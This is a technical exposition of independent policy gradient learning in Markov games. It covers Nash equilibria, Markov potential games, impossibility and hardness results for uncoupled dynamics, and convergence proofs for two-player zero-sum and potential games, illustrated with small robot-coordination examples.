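# Independent Policy Gradient and Nash Equilibria in Markov Games: What Convergence Requires

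## Markov games, Nash equilibria and what an independent learner may know

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies several decision-makers, or agents, that learn by trial and error in a shared environment, such as self-driving cars at a junction or robots in a warehouse. Each agent's actions affect the others' rewards and the situation they all face next. In independent policy gradient, one of the simplest methods in the field, each agent adjusts its own behaviour in the direction that raises its own expected reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. The natural resting point for such a group is a Nash equilibrium, a set of behaviours from which no agent gains by changing alone. Whether the group reaches one depends on the game, what each agent can observe, and what the agents agreed beforehand.

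### Games, policies and values

The usual model is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It has a finite set of states and n players. At each time step, all players see the current state s and act simultaneously, with each player i choosing an action aᵢ from its own finite set. Together, these actions form the joint action a. Player i then receives a reward rᵢ(s, a), and the game moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The reward and the transition probability both depend on the joint action, so in general no player alone controls its own reward or the next state. With a single player, the model is a Markov decision process, the standard setting of ordinary reinforcement learning.

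Player i's policy πᵢ gives the probability πᵢ(aᵢ | s) of choosing action aᵢ in state s. A policy profile π contains one policy per player, and π₋ᵢ denotes the policies of all players except i. Players randomize independently, so given the state, one player's action carries no information about another's.

There are two common ways to add up rewards. In a discounted game, play goes on for ever and later rewards count for less:

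Vᵢ(s, π) = E[ rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ·rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ²·rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

Here aₜ is the joint action at time t, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the game stops after any given step. With γ = 0.9, the average run lasts ten steps, and a player can estimate the infinite sum by adding up its undiscounted rewards until the game stops. In an episodic game, each episode lasts exactly H steps, all rewards count equally, and then a new episode begins. A policy may then depend on the step as well as the state, since an action that only brings later rewards may be worthwhile at step 2 but pointless at step H.

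Once the other players hold π₋ᵢ fixed, player i faces a single-agent problem, and a best response is any policy that solves it. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if every player's policy is a best response to the rest. Fink proved in 1964 that every finite discounted Markov game has one in stationary policies, meaning policies that look only at the current state. There may be several, and they may be worth different amounts to the same player. The Nash gap measures how far a profile is from equilibrium:

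Gap(π) = the largest, over players i, of [ max over πᵢ′ of Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ].

A profile whose gap is at most ε is an ε-Nash equilibrium. Leonardos and colleagues require this bound to hold from every starting state, whereas Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, requires it only on average over a starting distribution μ. The two definitions agree for exact equilibria when μ gives every state positive probability. They can differ for approximate equilibria, because an average gap of ε allows a gap of up to ε/μ(s) at a single state s.

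Learning produces a sequence of profiles, one per round, and theorems measure that sequence in different ways. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) defines Nash regret as the Nash gap averaged over T rounds. If that average is at most ε, then the gap in at least one round is also at most ε, so that round's profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium. This best-iterate guarantee does not identify the round, and a player who sees only its own rewards cannot work it out, because the gap depends on every player's best response. Last-iterate convergence is stronger because it requires the policies in use to approach equilibrium as learning goes on.

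### Two robots

A very small game makes these definitions concrete. Two robots each choose left (L) or right (R), once, and the game is over. Both receive 1 if both choose L, 0.6 if both choose R, and 0 if they choose differently. There is one state and one step, so each policy is a single number: robot 1 chooses L with probability x, robot 2 with probability y. Their common value is

v(x, y) = xy + 0.6(1 − x)(1 − y).

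Robot 1 earns y on average by choosing L and 0.6(1 − y) by choosing R. L is better when y > 0.6(1 − y), or y > 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. Below 0.375 R is better, and at 0.375 Robot 1 earns the same from either choice. The comparison for Robot 2 is identical, with x in place of y.

Both x = y = 1, worth 1 to each robot, and x = y = 0, worth 0.6 to each, are equilibria, because a robot that switches alone from either one gets 0. A robot randomises in equilibrium only if its two actions earn it the same amount, which requires the other robot's probability to be 0.375. The other robot is then randomising too, so the same condition applies to it. The only other equilibrium is therefore x = y = 0.375, where each robot earns 0.375.

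Neither robot can gain by deviating from (R, R) on its own, although both would prefer (L, L), so a proof that learners reach a Nash equilibrium does not show that they reach a good one. The robots can also play poorly when the gap is small. At x = y = 0.4, each robot earns 0.376 and could earn at most 0.4 by deviating, so the profile is a 0.024-Nash equilibrium. Yet the robots fail to match 48% of the time.

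### Gradient steps in a changing environment

Policy gradient treats a player's value as a function of the numbers that describe its policy, and climbs it. With direct parameterisation those numbers are the action probabilities themselves, one for each state and action. In a discounted game the slope has a simple form, which Ding and colleagues write out for several players:

∂Vᵢ / ∂πᵢ(aᵢ | s) = d(s) · Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) / (1 − γ).

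The factor d(s) is the share of discounted time that play spends in state s under the current profile. Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) is player i's expected total reward if it starts in s, takes aᵢ once and then returns to its policy, averaged over what the others do. The gradient toward a good action is therefore large in states that play visits often and almost zero in states it seldom reaches, however much is at stake there. With γ = 0.9, a one-point difference in Q between two actions becomes a gradient difference of 5 where d(s) = 0.5, and of 0.01 where d(s) = 0.001.

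The update itself is

πᵢ ← Proj( πᵢ + η·∇Vᵢ ),

where η is the step size. After the step the numbers usually no longer add up to one, so the player replaces them with the nearest point, in ordinary Euclidean distance, that is a probability distribution in every state. If a step takes (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.5), the projection gives (0.6, 0.4). If it takes (0.9, 0.1) to (1.2, 0.1), the projection gives (1, 0).

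The other players affect the slope only through d(s) and Qᵢ, and both are reflected in the states and rewards that player i observes. Player i can therefore estimate the slope without seeing anyone else's actions. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) has each player do this with REINFORCE, a classic estimator that multiplies an episode's total reward by the sum of the gradients of the log-probabilities of the player's own actions.

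The difficulty is that both quantities move when the others learn. From player i's side, the game is a single-agent problem with these rewards and transitions:

r̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

P̄ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

with both sums over the others' joint actions a₋ᵢ. The rules of the game, rᵢ and P, never change. But π₋ᵢ sits inside both sums, so each time another player updates, player i gets a new problem.

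In the robot example, while robot 2 plays L with probability 0.9, robot 1's average reward is 0.9 from L and 0.06 from R. If robot 2 later lowers that probability to 0.2, robot 1 averages 0.2 from L and 0.48 from R. Its old averages were accurate, but relying on them now would lead it to choose L, the worse action. Transition probabilities can shift in the same way. If a door opens only when two robots push together, robot 1's chance of getting through when it pushes equals the probability that robot 2 pushes.

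Single-agent theory does not cover this case. The survey *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) points out that classical reinforcement learning assumes a stationary environment with no other adaptive agents. In *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021) describe the feedback loop that arises when other agents do adapt. One agent's improvement prompts the others to adjust, and they may be responding to strategies that are already out of date.

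### Markov potential games

One class of games keeps this loop under control. A Markov game is a Markov potential game if there is a single function Φ, the potential, such that

Φ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every player i, every state s, every pair of policies πᵢ and πᵢ′, and every choice of π₋ᵢ. Whenever one player changes policy alone, the change in that player's value equals the change in Φ. Since Φ is the same function for everybody, a step that helps one player while the others stand still also raises the common quantity. The episodic definition is the same, with the H-step value in place of the discounted one.

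Φ takes policies as its input and compares long-run values. Some authors use the same name for games that have a potential in each state taken separately, but Ding and colleagues point out that these form a different class.

Leonardos and colleagues give an equivalent form that is easier to picture:

Vᵢ(s, π) = Φ(s, π) + Uᵢ(s, π₋ᵢ).

Each player's value is the shared potential Φ plus a private term that does not depend on the player's own policy. In the special case of identical rewards, where every player receives the same reward at every step, all players have the same value function V, so Φ = V satisfies the definition with a private term of zero. For the robots, Φ(x, y) = xy + 0.6(1 − x)(1 − y).

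The class is wider than teams with one shared reward. Pay robot 1 a bonus of 0.5 whenever robot 2 chooses L, and robot 1's value becomes v(x, y) + 0.5y. The rewards now differ, but robot 1 has no influence on the bonus, so the potential and all three equilibria stay where they were. (With several states a bonus like this can break the equation, because a player's actions may affect how often the bonus state comes up.)

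A profile that maximises Φ is always a Nash equilibrium, since no player can raise Φ alone. A Nash equilibrium need not maximise Φ, and (R, R) is an example. The Markov α-potential game is a looser version in which, when one player changes policy, the change in that player's value and the change in Φ may differ by up to α.

### The help that a theorem may assume

A convergence theorem needs more than a class of games. It also needs assumptions about where the players' information comes from and how their updates fit together in time. Eight kinds of help recur in this literature, and warehouse robots can illustrate each:

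- Exact gradients or values: before each update, an oracle hands every robot the true slope of its expected reward, or the true value of each of its actions, at the policies now in use.
- A simulator: an engineer enters "both robots at the loading dock, one turns left, one waits" and reads off a random outcome, and no robot has to drive there.
- Restarts from a well-spread distribution of states: after every run, someone puts the robots back at random spots, chosen so that every corner of the warehouse gets its share of runs.
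- Frozen policies: all robots keep their policies unchanged for a thousand steps while they gather data, and only then update.
- Common step sizes or schedules: all robots use η = 0.01, or they agree that one of them will learn a hundred times more slowly than the other.
- Turn-taking: robot 1 learns for a week while the rest stay as they are, then robot 2 has its week.
- Messages: after each run the robots radio their actions, rewards or value estimates to one another.
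- Shared random numbers: before each run all robots read the same dice roll and use it to decide which stored policy to play.

The source of the data affects how many iterations or samples a method needs, as well as what its result means. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) analyses potential games in a class somewhat broader than Markov games and gives bounds for three sources. Its method needs on the order of 1/ε² iterations with exact gradients, about 1/ε⁴ samples with a generative model (a simulator that accepts any state and action), and about 1/ε⁵ samples when the players can only follow their own policies and record what happens. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, these bounds come to 100 iterations, 10,000 samples and 100,000 samples.

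*RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of simulator access: online access, where the learner can only continue playing or reset to an initial state; local access, where it can return to any state it has already visited; and random access, where it can query any state and action. In a game, each query must specify the joint action, which a single player cannot do alone, so whoever uses the simulator chooses actions for all the players.

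Restarts matter because of the factor d(s) in the gradient. Leonardos and colleagues measure the problem with a distribution mismatch coefficient,

D = the largest value, over policies π and states s, of d(s)/μ(s),

where d is the visitation under π when play starts from μ. If μ puts probability 0.01 on some state and a policy spends half its discounted time there, D is at least 50. If μ misses the state altogether, D is infinite and a bound that contains D is empty. A start distribution that covers every state keeps D finite, though possibly very large when there are many states. In the laboratory one can often choose μ. Robots in a working warehouse mostly start from wherever they stopped.

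Assumptions about timing are easier to overlook. The algorithm of Yongacoglu and colleagues relies on exploration phases, during which all players keep their policies fixed so that each can evaluate its own. This makes the environment stationary within each phase, but the players need a common clock. In Daskalakis and colleagues' method for two-player zero-sum games, one player must use a much smaller step size than the other, so the players have to agree beforehand which of them will use it. Daskalakis and colleagues acknowledge that this requires a small amount of coordination, and reserve the term "strong independence" for settings that forbid it.

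Turn-taking goes further by keeping the environment fixed while a player learns, so standard single-agent methods apply. One example is Nash-CA, an algorithm for episodic potential games from *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2021). Each player in turn looks for a better policy while the others keep theirs, and then only the player with the largest estimated improvement switches. Because someone must schedule the turns and compare the improvements, *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) does not count the method as decentralised.

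Players can divide the computation by exchanging messages, but Mao and colleagues consider this unrealistic where links are expensive or unreliable, for instance between drones surveying a field. Several algorithms for general Markov games rely on shared random numbers, because they output a distribution over past policies and the players must draw the same index from it when they play. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, exclude shared random numbers and all communication, and call the learning that remains radically uncoupled.

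### What "independent" covers

In its most common sense, independent learning means that each player learns from the states and its own actions and rewards, and never sees the other players' actions, rewards or policies. Two related terms are narrower. Bandit feedback means that a player sees only the reward for the action it took, not what its other actions would have earned. Model-free means that a player never knows or estimates the transition probabilities. Mao and colleagues list individual, decentralised and agnostic learning as other names for much the same setting, and Yongacoglu and colleagues add "payoff-based".

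Papers that use the word "independent", or a close synonym, combine it with different items from the list above, so the word alone does not specify what a learner knows. The setting in *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games* (Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is among the strictest. Its players see the state and their own realised reward, and do not know that other players exist.

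| Work | What a player receives | How the players' learning fits together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leonardos and colleagues, exact-gradient theorem | the true gradient of its own value | one step size, simultaneous updates |
| Ding and colleagues | an evaluation of its policy, or sample trajectories, from a "game oracle" | one step size, simultaneous updates |
| Daskalakis and colleagues | states, own actions and own rewards, episode by episode | prior agreement on who learns slowly |
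| Yongacoglu and colleagues | states, own actions and own costs | phases with frozen policies |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | states and own rewards, step by step | step sizes may differ between players |
| Yorulmaz and colleagues | exact action values in one version, own trajectory in the other | episodes with frozen policies, no shared random numbers |

Etesami's comparison of earlier work has an "Independent" column, with a "Yes" for both a method that requires exact policy quantities and Maheshwari and colleagues' method, which uses one payoff sample at a time. Both entries are correct, since neither method lets a player observe the others, but they don't show how hard the learning problem was.

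Maheshwari and colleagues argue that gradient methods require coordination, because computing a value function and its derivatives takes a simulator, an oracle or an exchange of strategies and payoffs. That is fair for exact gradients, but it goes too far as a general claim, since the REINFORCE estimate uses only a player's own trajectory. The estimate does require that all players keep their policies fixed until the episode ends, and that the game then starts afresh.

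## Limits on independent learning, and the first success in zero-sum games

Researchers had good reason to doubt that independent learners would reach a Nash equilibrium without communicating. As Garrido-Merchán notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), each learner's problem can no longer be treated as a single-agent problem once the others learn too.

Matching pennies is enough to show the trouble. Two players each show heads or tails, and player 2 wins 1 from player 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If player 1 shows heads with probability x and player 2 with probability y, player 2's expected winnings are

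f(x, y) = (2x − 1)(2y − 1),

and the only equilibrium is x = y = 0.5. Let both players follow the exact slope of their own payoff with step size 0.05. Each simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1.04, so a pair that starts 0.1 away is twice as far away after about 35 rounds. The players circle the equilibrium in widening loops until they hit the edges of the square. A smaller step size slows the spiral but does not reverse it.

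### The uncoupled-dynamics theorem

Perhaps a better rule than plain gradient steps would work in every game. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that a large class of rules cannot. They call a rule uncoupled if each player's adjustment may depend on its own payoff function and on everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Their rules have the form

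dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ),

where x is the current strategy profile and uᵢ is player i's payoff function. Such a rule is deterministic, runs in continuous time and is stationary, meaning that the direction of movement depends on the current profile alone and not on the date or the past. Hart and Mas-Colell also assume that F is continuously differentiable and that small displacements from the equilibrium die out exponentially. Under these conditions, no uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium from every starting point in every game. This remains true for families of games that all have exactly one equilibrium, and even for arbitrarily small neighbourhoods of certain games.

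The proof is short for a three-player game due to James Jordan. Each player has two actions and wants to mismatch the next player in a circle, so player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A mismatch gives a player a payoff of 1, and in the only equilibrium everyone plays each action with probability 0.5. Suppose one payoff changes, so that player 3 receives a instead of 1 when it mismatches with its first action. Player 3 is then indifferent between its actions only if player 1 plays its own first action with probability a/(1 + a). With a = 1.1, player 1 plays its first action with probability 0.524 in the new equilibrium, and the other two still play theirs with probability 0.5.

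A rule that converges in the new game must leave every player's strategy unchanged at the new equilibrium. Player 1's payoff function is the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule changes player 1's strategy in the same way in both. Player 1's strategy must therefore also stay unchanged at (0.524, 0.5, 0.5) in the original game, and the same argument applies to every nearby value of its own probability. This means that small changes in player 1's probability don't affect how fast it moves while the other two probabilities stay at 0.5. The same holds for players 2 and 3.

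The nine partial derivatives of F at the equilibrium form a 3 × 3 matrix, the Jacobian. Its diagonal is zero, as just shown, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. Stability requires all of them to have negative real parts, which would make the sum negative, so the equilibrium cannot be stable. For gradient ascent the eigenvalues are −2 and 1 ± 1.73i, and the positive real parts make the players spiral away from the equilibrium.

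The argument does not assume that players are rational or try to raise their payoffs. If a rule may depend on all the payoff functions, convergence is easy to achieve. When there is a unique equilibrium x*, the rule dx/dt = x* − x converges to it. The theorem holds even though its players see one another's mixed strategies, which independent learners do not. It does not rule out convergence in special classes of games. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules do converge in two-person zero-sum games and two-person potential games, where one player's payoffs carry information about the other's.

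### What randomness and memory recover

Most actual learners randomise and remember, so the 2003 theorem does not cover them. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, studied such learners in repeated one-shot games, where every player sees all past actions but knows only its own payoff function. Even with randomisation, no stationary uncoupled rule that reacts only to the previous round is certain to settle on a pure equilibrium (one in which no player randomises) in every game that has one. A player who is already best-replying has to stay put, because the others' payoffs, which it does not know, might make the current profile the only equilibrium. In one of the paper's games, at least one player is always best-replying, and play that starts outside the pure equilibrium never reaches it.

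Players can overcome this obstacle by remembering one more round. If the last two rounds were identical and a player's action was a best reply, the player repeats it. Otherwise, the player picks an action uniformly at random. Once the group has played a pure equilibrium twice in a row, everyone repeats it forever. From any other situation, the group has a positive chance of reaching this state within three rounds, so it settles on a pure equilibrium with probability one.

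This procedure is an exhaustive search combined with a test, and it is slow. With ten players, two actions each and a single pure equilibrium, a random round hits the equilibrium with probability 1/1,024, and two hits in a row take about a million rounds. In games with only mixed equilibria, a longer but finite recall can bring the long-run frequencies of play to an approximate equilibrium, but it cannot do so for the probabilities that players use in each round. That requires finite memory, which lets players retain information indefinitely instead of losing it after a fixed number of rounds.

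Players can achieve a weaker guarantee with even less information. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret Testing*, gave rules that use neither the opponent's payoffs nor its actions and whose round-by-round behaviour comes arbitrarily close to Nash behaviour in any finite two-person game. Babichenko proved in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria* that no single rule that ignores the others' actions and payoffs leads to a pure equilibrium in almost all games that have one, though a given rule may do so in many games, as Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026) report in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*. Such rules can still lead to approximate equilibria.

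### Communication, starting points and continuous control

The slowness of exhaustive search is partly unavoidable. In *How Long to Equilibrium?*, Hart and Mansour counted the bits that players must transmit, through their actions or otherwise, to reach an equilibrium when each initially knows only its own payoff function. For both pure and mixed Nash equilibria, the numbers of bits and steps grow exponentially with the number of players. The payoff tables grow at a similar pace, since 30 players with two actions each have about a billion joint actions. Hart reports in *Dynamics and Equilibria* that a polynomial number of bits is enough for a correlated equilibrium, a weaker notion described below.

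Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove removed the informational restriction. According to Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, Milionis et al. used Conley index theory, a branch of topology, to construct games in which every dynamics fails to reach Nash equilibrium from some starting points. The obstacle is the shape of the equilibrium set. If a game has a single equilibrium x*, the rule dx/dt = x* − x converges to it from every starting point, so such a game cannot be an example.

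Mazumdar and colleagues (2020) studied policy gradient itself, in linear-quadratic games. In these games, the state is a vector of real numbers, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the players' actions, and costs are quadratic. Daskalakis and colleagues cite this work for the finding that independent policy gradient can fail to converge in general-sum linear-quadratic games, even when it starts very close to an equilibrium. These games have continuous states and actions, so they fall outside the finite model, but they are a standard test case for control methods.

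### Computational hardness

All of these limits apply even to players with unlimited computing power. Computational hardness is a separate limit that applies even to a central computer that knows every payoff and transition probability. The relevant class of problems is PPAD. In its defining problem, the solver starts with one end of a path in an enormous graph and a way to step forwards and backwards, and must find the end of some path. Such an end must exist, but the path may be exponentially long, and no known polynomial-time method always finds one.

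Yorulmaz and colleagues collect three hardness results of this kind, including two about computing equilibria. Computing a Nash equilibrium is already PPAD-complete in one-shot games. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang showed in 2023 that computing even a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard in discounted general-sum Markov games. In one-shot games, by contrast, simple learning rules find coarse correlated equilibria quickly.

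In the third result, Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) proved that reaching "no regret" for all players through independent learning is PPAD-hard in finite-horizon general-sum Markov games. A player's ordinary regret is the extra reward it would have earned by using the best single policy throughout the run, and a learner has no regret if its average regret per episode goes to zero.

The reduction turns a one-shot game into an H-step Markov game. If T episodes leave all players with little regret, drawing one of the T policy profiles at random gives a coarse correlated equilibrium. As long as T is well below exponential in H, a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game can be extracted from these profiles, because with so few of them, a player who watches the early steps can work out which profile is in use and respond to it. Centralising the computation does not help, because finding such a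 short list of profiles is itself the hard problem.

Most of these results leave potential games alone, for different reasons:

| Result | Does it cover potential games? |
| --- | --- |
| Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem on deterministic rules | No. It needs a family that contains every game near the counterexample, and most small changes to a game's payoffs destroy a potential. |
| Hart and Mas-Colell's result on one-round recall | No. Both counterexamples contain a closed loop of profitable switches, which is impossible when every such switch raises Φ. |
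| Hart and Mansour's communication bounds | Not settled by the general bounds, which describe the worst case over all games. |
| Babichenko's limit on payoff-only rules | No. Such rules reach pure equilibria in weakly acyclic games, a class that includes finite one-shot potential games. |
| Milionis and colleagues' topological result | No. In a one-shot potential game, gradient flow raises Φ until no player can gain. |
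| Mazumdar and colleagues' linear-quadratic result | Not settled. The result concerns general-sum games as a class. |
| The three PPAD results | No. Gradient methods find approximate Nash equilibria of potential games in polynomially many iterations when D is moderate, and a Nash equilibrium also solves the other two problems. |

The convergence proofs for Markov potential games use this gap, but independent learners are not helpless in general games either.

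### Correlated equilibria in general games

In a correlated equilibrium, a common random signal gives each player a recommended action, and no player gains by disobeying after seeing its own recommendation. A traffic light is the usual example. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no player gains by deciding, before the signal arrives, to ignore it and follow some other policy.

The two robots from the earlier example show how a correlated equilibrium can differ from a Nash equilibrium. Suppose both robots go left when a shared coin lands heads and right when it lands tails. Each earns 0.8 on average, while a robot that ignored the coin would earn 0.5 by always going left or 0.3 by always going right. This is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because the robots' actions depend on the same coin. If each robot tossed its own coin, each would earn 0.4 on average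 and could get 0.5 by always going left.

Yorulmaz and colleagues proved in 2026 that independent learners can reach approximate coarse correlated equilibria in any discounted general-sum Markov game. The result is limited because the players have no shared source of randomness, and the equilibrium is the record of their learning. Averaged over past episodes, no player would have gained by replacing its policies with any single alternative, even one that reacts to the history of play.

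Their algorithm first handles an episodic game with H steps. Every player updates its policy separately at each step by optimistic mirror descent, a relative of gradient ascent that uses the latest action values as a forecast of the next ones. The step size at step h is proportional to T^(−αₕ), with

αₕ = (3(H − h) + 1)/(3H + 1),

so policies for early steps change slowly and policies for late steps change fast. With H = 2 and ten million episodes, the step size is 0.0001 at the first step and 0.1 at the second, in units of the base step size. The schedule addresses a difficulty that one-shot games do not have. Changes to early policies alter which later situations arise and how often, and if they are slow enough, the later policies can keep up.

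With exact action values, the equilibrium error after T episodes is of order T^(−3/(3H+1)). To reduce it by a factor of ten, the players need about 215 times as many episodes when H = 2, and about 20 billion times as many when H = 10. For discounted games, Yorulmaz and colleagues truncate the game after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε), when the remaining rewards are negligible. The number of episodes is then quasi-polynomial, roughly 1/ε raised to a multiple of log(1/ε). This is far fewer than exponential but still impractical. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the game is truncated after 51 steps, and the guarantee requires more than 10⁵¹ episodes.

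A version for players who see only their own trajectories also assumes that every state comes up with at least some fixed probability whenever all players keep exploring a little. In trials on four small games, with 20 runs each and batches of 500 episodes between updates, the average error fell under this feedback.

A much faster algorithm may not exist, because Yorulmaz and colleagues also proved that, if PPAD problems require exponential time, no polynomial-time algorithm can find such a list of profiles to inverse-polynomial accuracy for any fixed discount factor. This assumption is stronger than the usual one, that PPAD problems cannot be solved in polynomial time, but it is common in this area.

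### Two-player zero-sum games: one slow learner, one fast

In two-player zero-sum games, independent learners can aim for a Nash equilibrium itself. The min-player chooses a policy x to lower the value V(x, y), and the max-player chooses a policy y to raise it, where V is averaged over a starting distribution ρ. Shapley proved that such a game has a single equilibrium value V*, which each player can guarantee whatever the other does.

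Anne Condon's work from 1990 had already hinted at how learning might succeed. In games where only one player acts in each state, two players who both jump to best responses can cycle for ever, and so can two players who both run policy iteration, a standard single-agent method that improves a policy in stages. If one player runs policy iteration while the other best-responds each time, the process converges. Daskalakis and colleagues achieve a similar asymmetry with ordinary gradient steps, by giving the min-player a much smaller step size than the max-player:

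x ← Proj(x − ηₓ·gₓ), y ← Proj(y + ηᵧ·gᵧ), with ηₓ ≪ ηᵧ.

Here g is each player's REINFORCE estimate of its gradient. The fast player nearly finishes responding to the slow player's x before x changes noticeably.

REINFORCE divides by the probability of the action taken, so an action with probability 0.001 contributes a term a thousand times the size of the reward. To limit the resulting noise, both players explore. The min-player follows x with probability 1 − εₓ and picks a uniformly random action with probability εₓ, and the max-player does the same with its own rate εᵧ. More exploration gives a steadier estimate but moves the policies further from the ones the players are trying to learn, so the proof has to balance these two effects.

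The argument rests on a property called gradient domination. V is not convex in x, so a policy might in principle sit in a poor local minimum. Daskalakis and colleagues rule this out with the inequality

V(x, y) − min over x′ of V(x′, y) ≤ (C/ζ)·G(x, y) + 2C·εₓ/ζ³.

The left side is what the min-player could gain by best-responding to y. G is the largest improvement, as estimated from the slope at x, from moving to any other policy, ζ is the smallest probability that the game stops at any step, and C is a mismatch coefficient. If G is close to zero, x is close to a best response to y, apart from the small exploration term. The same holds for the max-player with the roles reversed.

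The coefficient C has the same role as D, but it only compares the starting distribution with the states visited when one player best-responds to the other. Daskalakis and colleagues give a five-state game in which the starting distribution gives one state zero probability, and play reaches that state only if both players choose their worse action. In this game C is finite, but a coefficient taken over all pairs of policies is infinite.

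Players can circle even when gradient domination holds on both sides, as in matching pennies. The proof therefore tracks the min-player's worst-case value, W(x) = max over y of V(x, y), whose minimum is V*. If the max-player always best-responded exactly, the min-player's steps would be noisy descent steps on W. W can have kinks where the best response switches, so the analysis uses a smoothed version, the Moreau envelope. Known results then show that the envelope's slope becomes small.

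The remaining step is to replace the exact best response with a fast learner. Because x changes little between the max-player's steps, gradient domination for y keeps the max-player's average shortfall from the best response small. Gradient domination for x then implies that the error in value is small when the slope of W is small. Earlier two-speed proofs required V to be concave in y, which fails in Markov games.

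The resulting theorem bounds the min-player's error averaged over N episodes:

E[ (1/N)·Σ W(xₖ) ] − V* ≤ ε.

For fixed game parameters, the step sizes are of order ε^10.5 and ε^6, the exploration rates are of order ε and ε², and the number of episodes is of order 1/ε^12.5. Halving the error thus takes almost 5,800 times as many episodes. The bound also grows as C^17.5 and as 1/ζ^48.5, so it is useless for predicting running time. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise these exponents, and the theorem matters because the bound is finite and polynomial. They describe it as the first finite-sample guarantee of global convergence for independent policy gradient in zero-sum Markov games. A concurrent method, Nash V-learning, had much better bounds with no mismatch coefficient, but its policies depend on the history of play, not just the current state.

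The theorem guarantees convergence only in a limited sense. A policy drawn at random from the min-player's run has expected error at most ε, but the last policy may be worse, and the max-player has no guarantee. Matching pennies again shows why. With exact gradients and step sizes of 0.0005 for player 1 and 0.05 for player 2, player 1's probability of heads eventually swings between about 0.45 and 0.55, so an opponent could win at most about 0.1 per round against it. Player 2's probability keeps moving between 0 and 1, and at either end an opponent could win 1 per round. The players can obtain a good policy for each of them by running the whole procedure again with the roles exchanged, which takes twice as long in total.

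### Why the step sizes are a prior agreement

The players exchange nothing during learning, but someone must decide before the first episode which of them uses the smaller step size, because neither can work this out from its own states, actions and rewards. If both use the small step size, they learn at the same speed and neither is close to best-responding to the other, so the proof no longer applies. In matching pennies with exact gradients, their strategies would spiral outwards again.

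The players must also agree on more than a single bit. The step sizes in the full theorem depend on the number of states, on C and ζ, and on the larger of the two players' action counts. A player that sets its step size by the theorem therefore needs some information about how many actions its opponent has, even though it never observes the opponent's actions.

To treat both players alike, Daskalakis and colleagues considered the extragradient method. Each player takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to update from its starting point. With equal step sizes, the method converged in their experiments on small random games, but they could not prove convergence. The standard tool for such proofs requires a fixed target that the update direction never points away from, and they found a one-state game with two actions per player that has no such target. They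 left last-iterate convergence open even for one-state games with exact gradients.

Later work achieved fast last-iterate convergence in two-player zero-sum games, as Ma (2026) recounts in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*. In the best of these results, the number of iterations grows almost linearly in 1/ε. Ma extends that rate to some games with more players, but assumes that all players know the rewards and transition probabilities and reveal their policies after every update. Zero-sum methods that learn only from a player's own payoffs required a different approach.

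## The 2021 proofs for Markov potential games with exact gradients

In Markov potential games, any number of independent gradient learners can learn at the same speed, whereas two-player zero-sum games needed one slow player and one fast one. This holds at least if each player receives the exact gradient of its own value before every update. In 2021, Leonardos and colleagues proved this, and Zhang, Ren and Li proved it in parallel in *Gradient play in stochastic games*. Both proofs show that the players' combined updates increase the potential Φ and can stop only at a Nash equilibrium.

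### Separate steps add up to one climb

Player i's value is the potential Φ(π) plus a private term Uᵢ(π₋ᵢ), which drops out when player i takes the slope of its value in its own action probabilities:

∂Vᵢ / ∂πᵢ(aᵢ | s) = ∂Φ / ∂πᵢ(aᵢ | s).

A player that follows its own gradient therefore also follows the gradient of Φ in its own coordinates, even if it doesn't know that Φ exists. Together, the n players' gradients make up the full gradient of Φ.

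After a gradient step, each player projects only its own policy. The squared distance between two profiles is the sum of the players' squared distances, and no constraint ties one player's probabilities to another's. The n separate projections therefore produce the nearest valid profile, and a round of simultaneous updates is the same as

π ← Proj( π + η·∇Φ(π) ),

which is ordinary projected gradient ascent on a single function.

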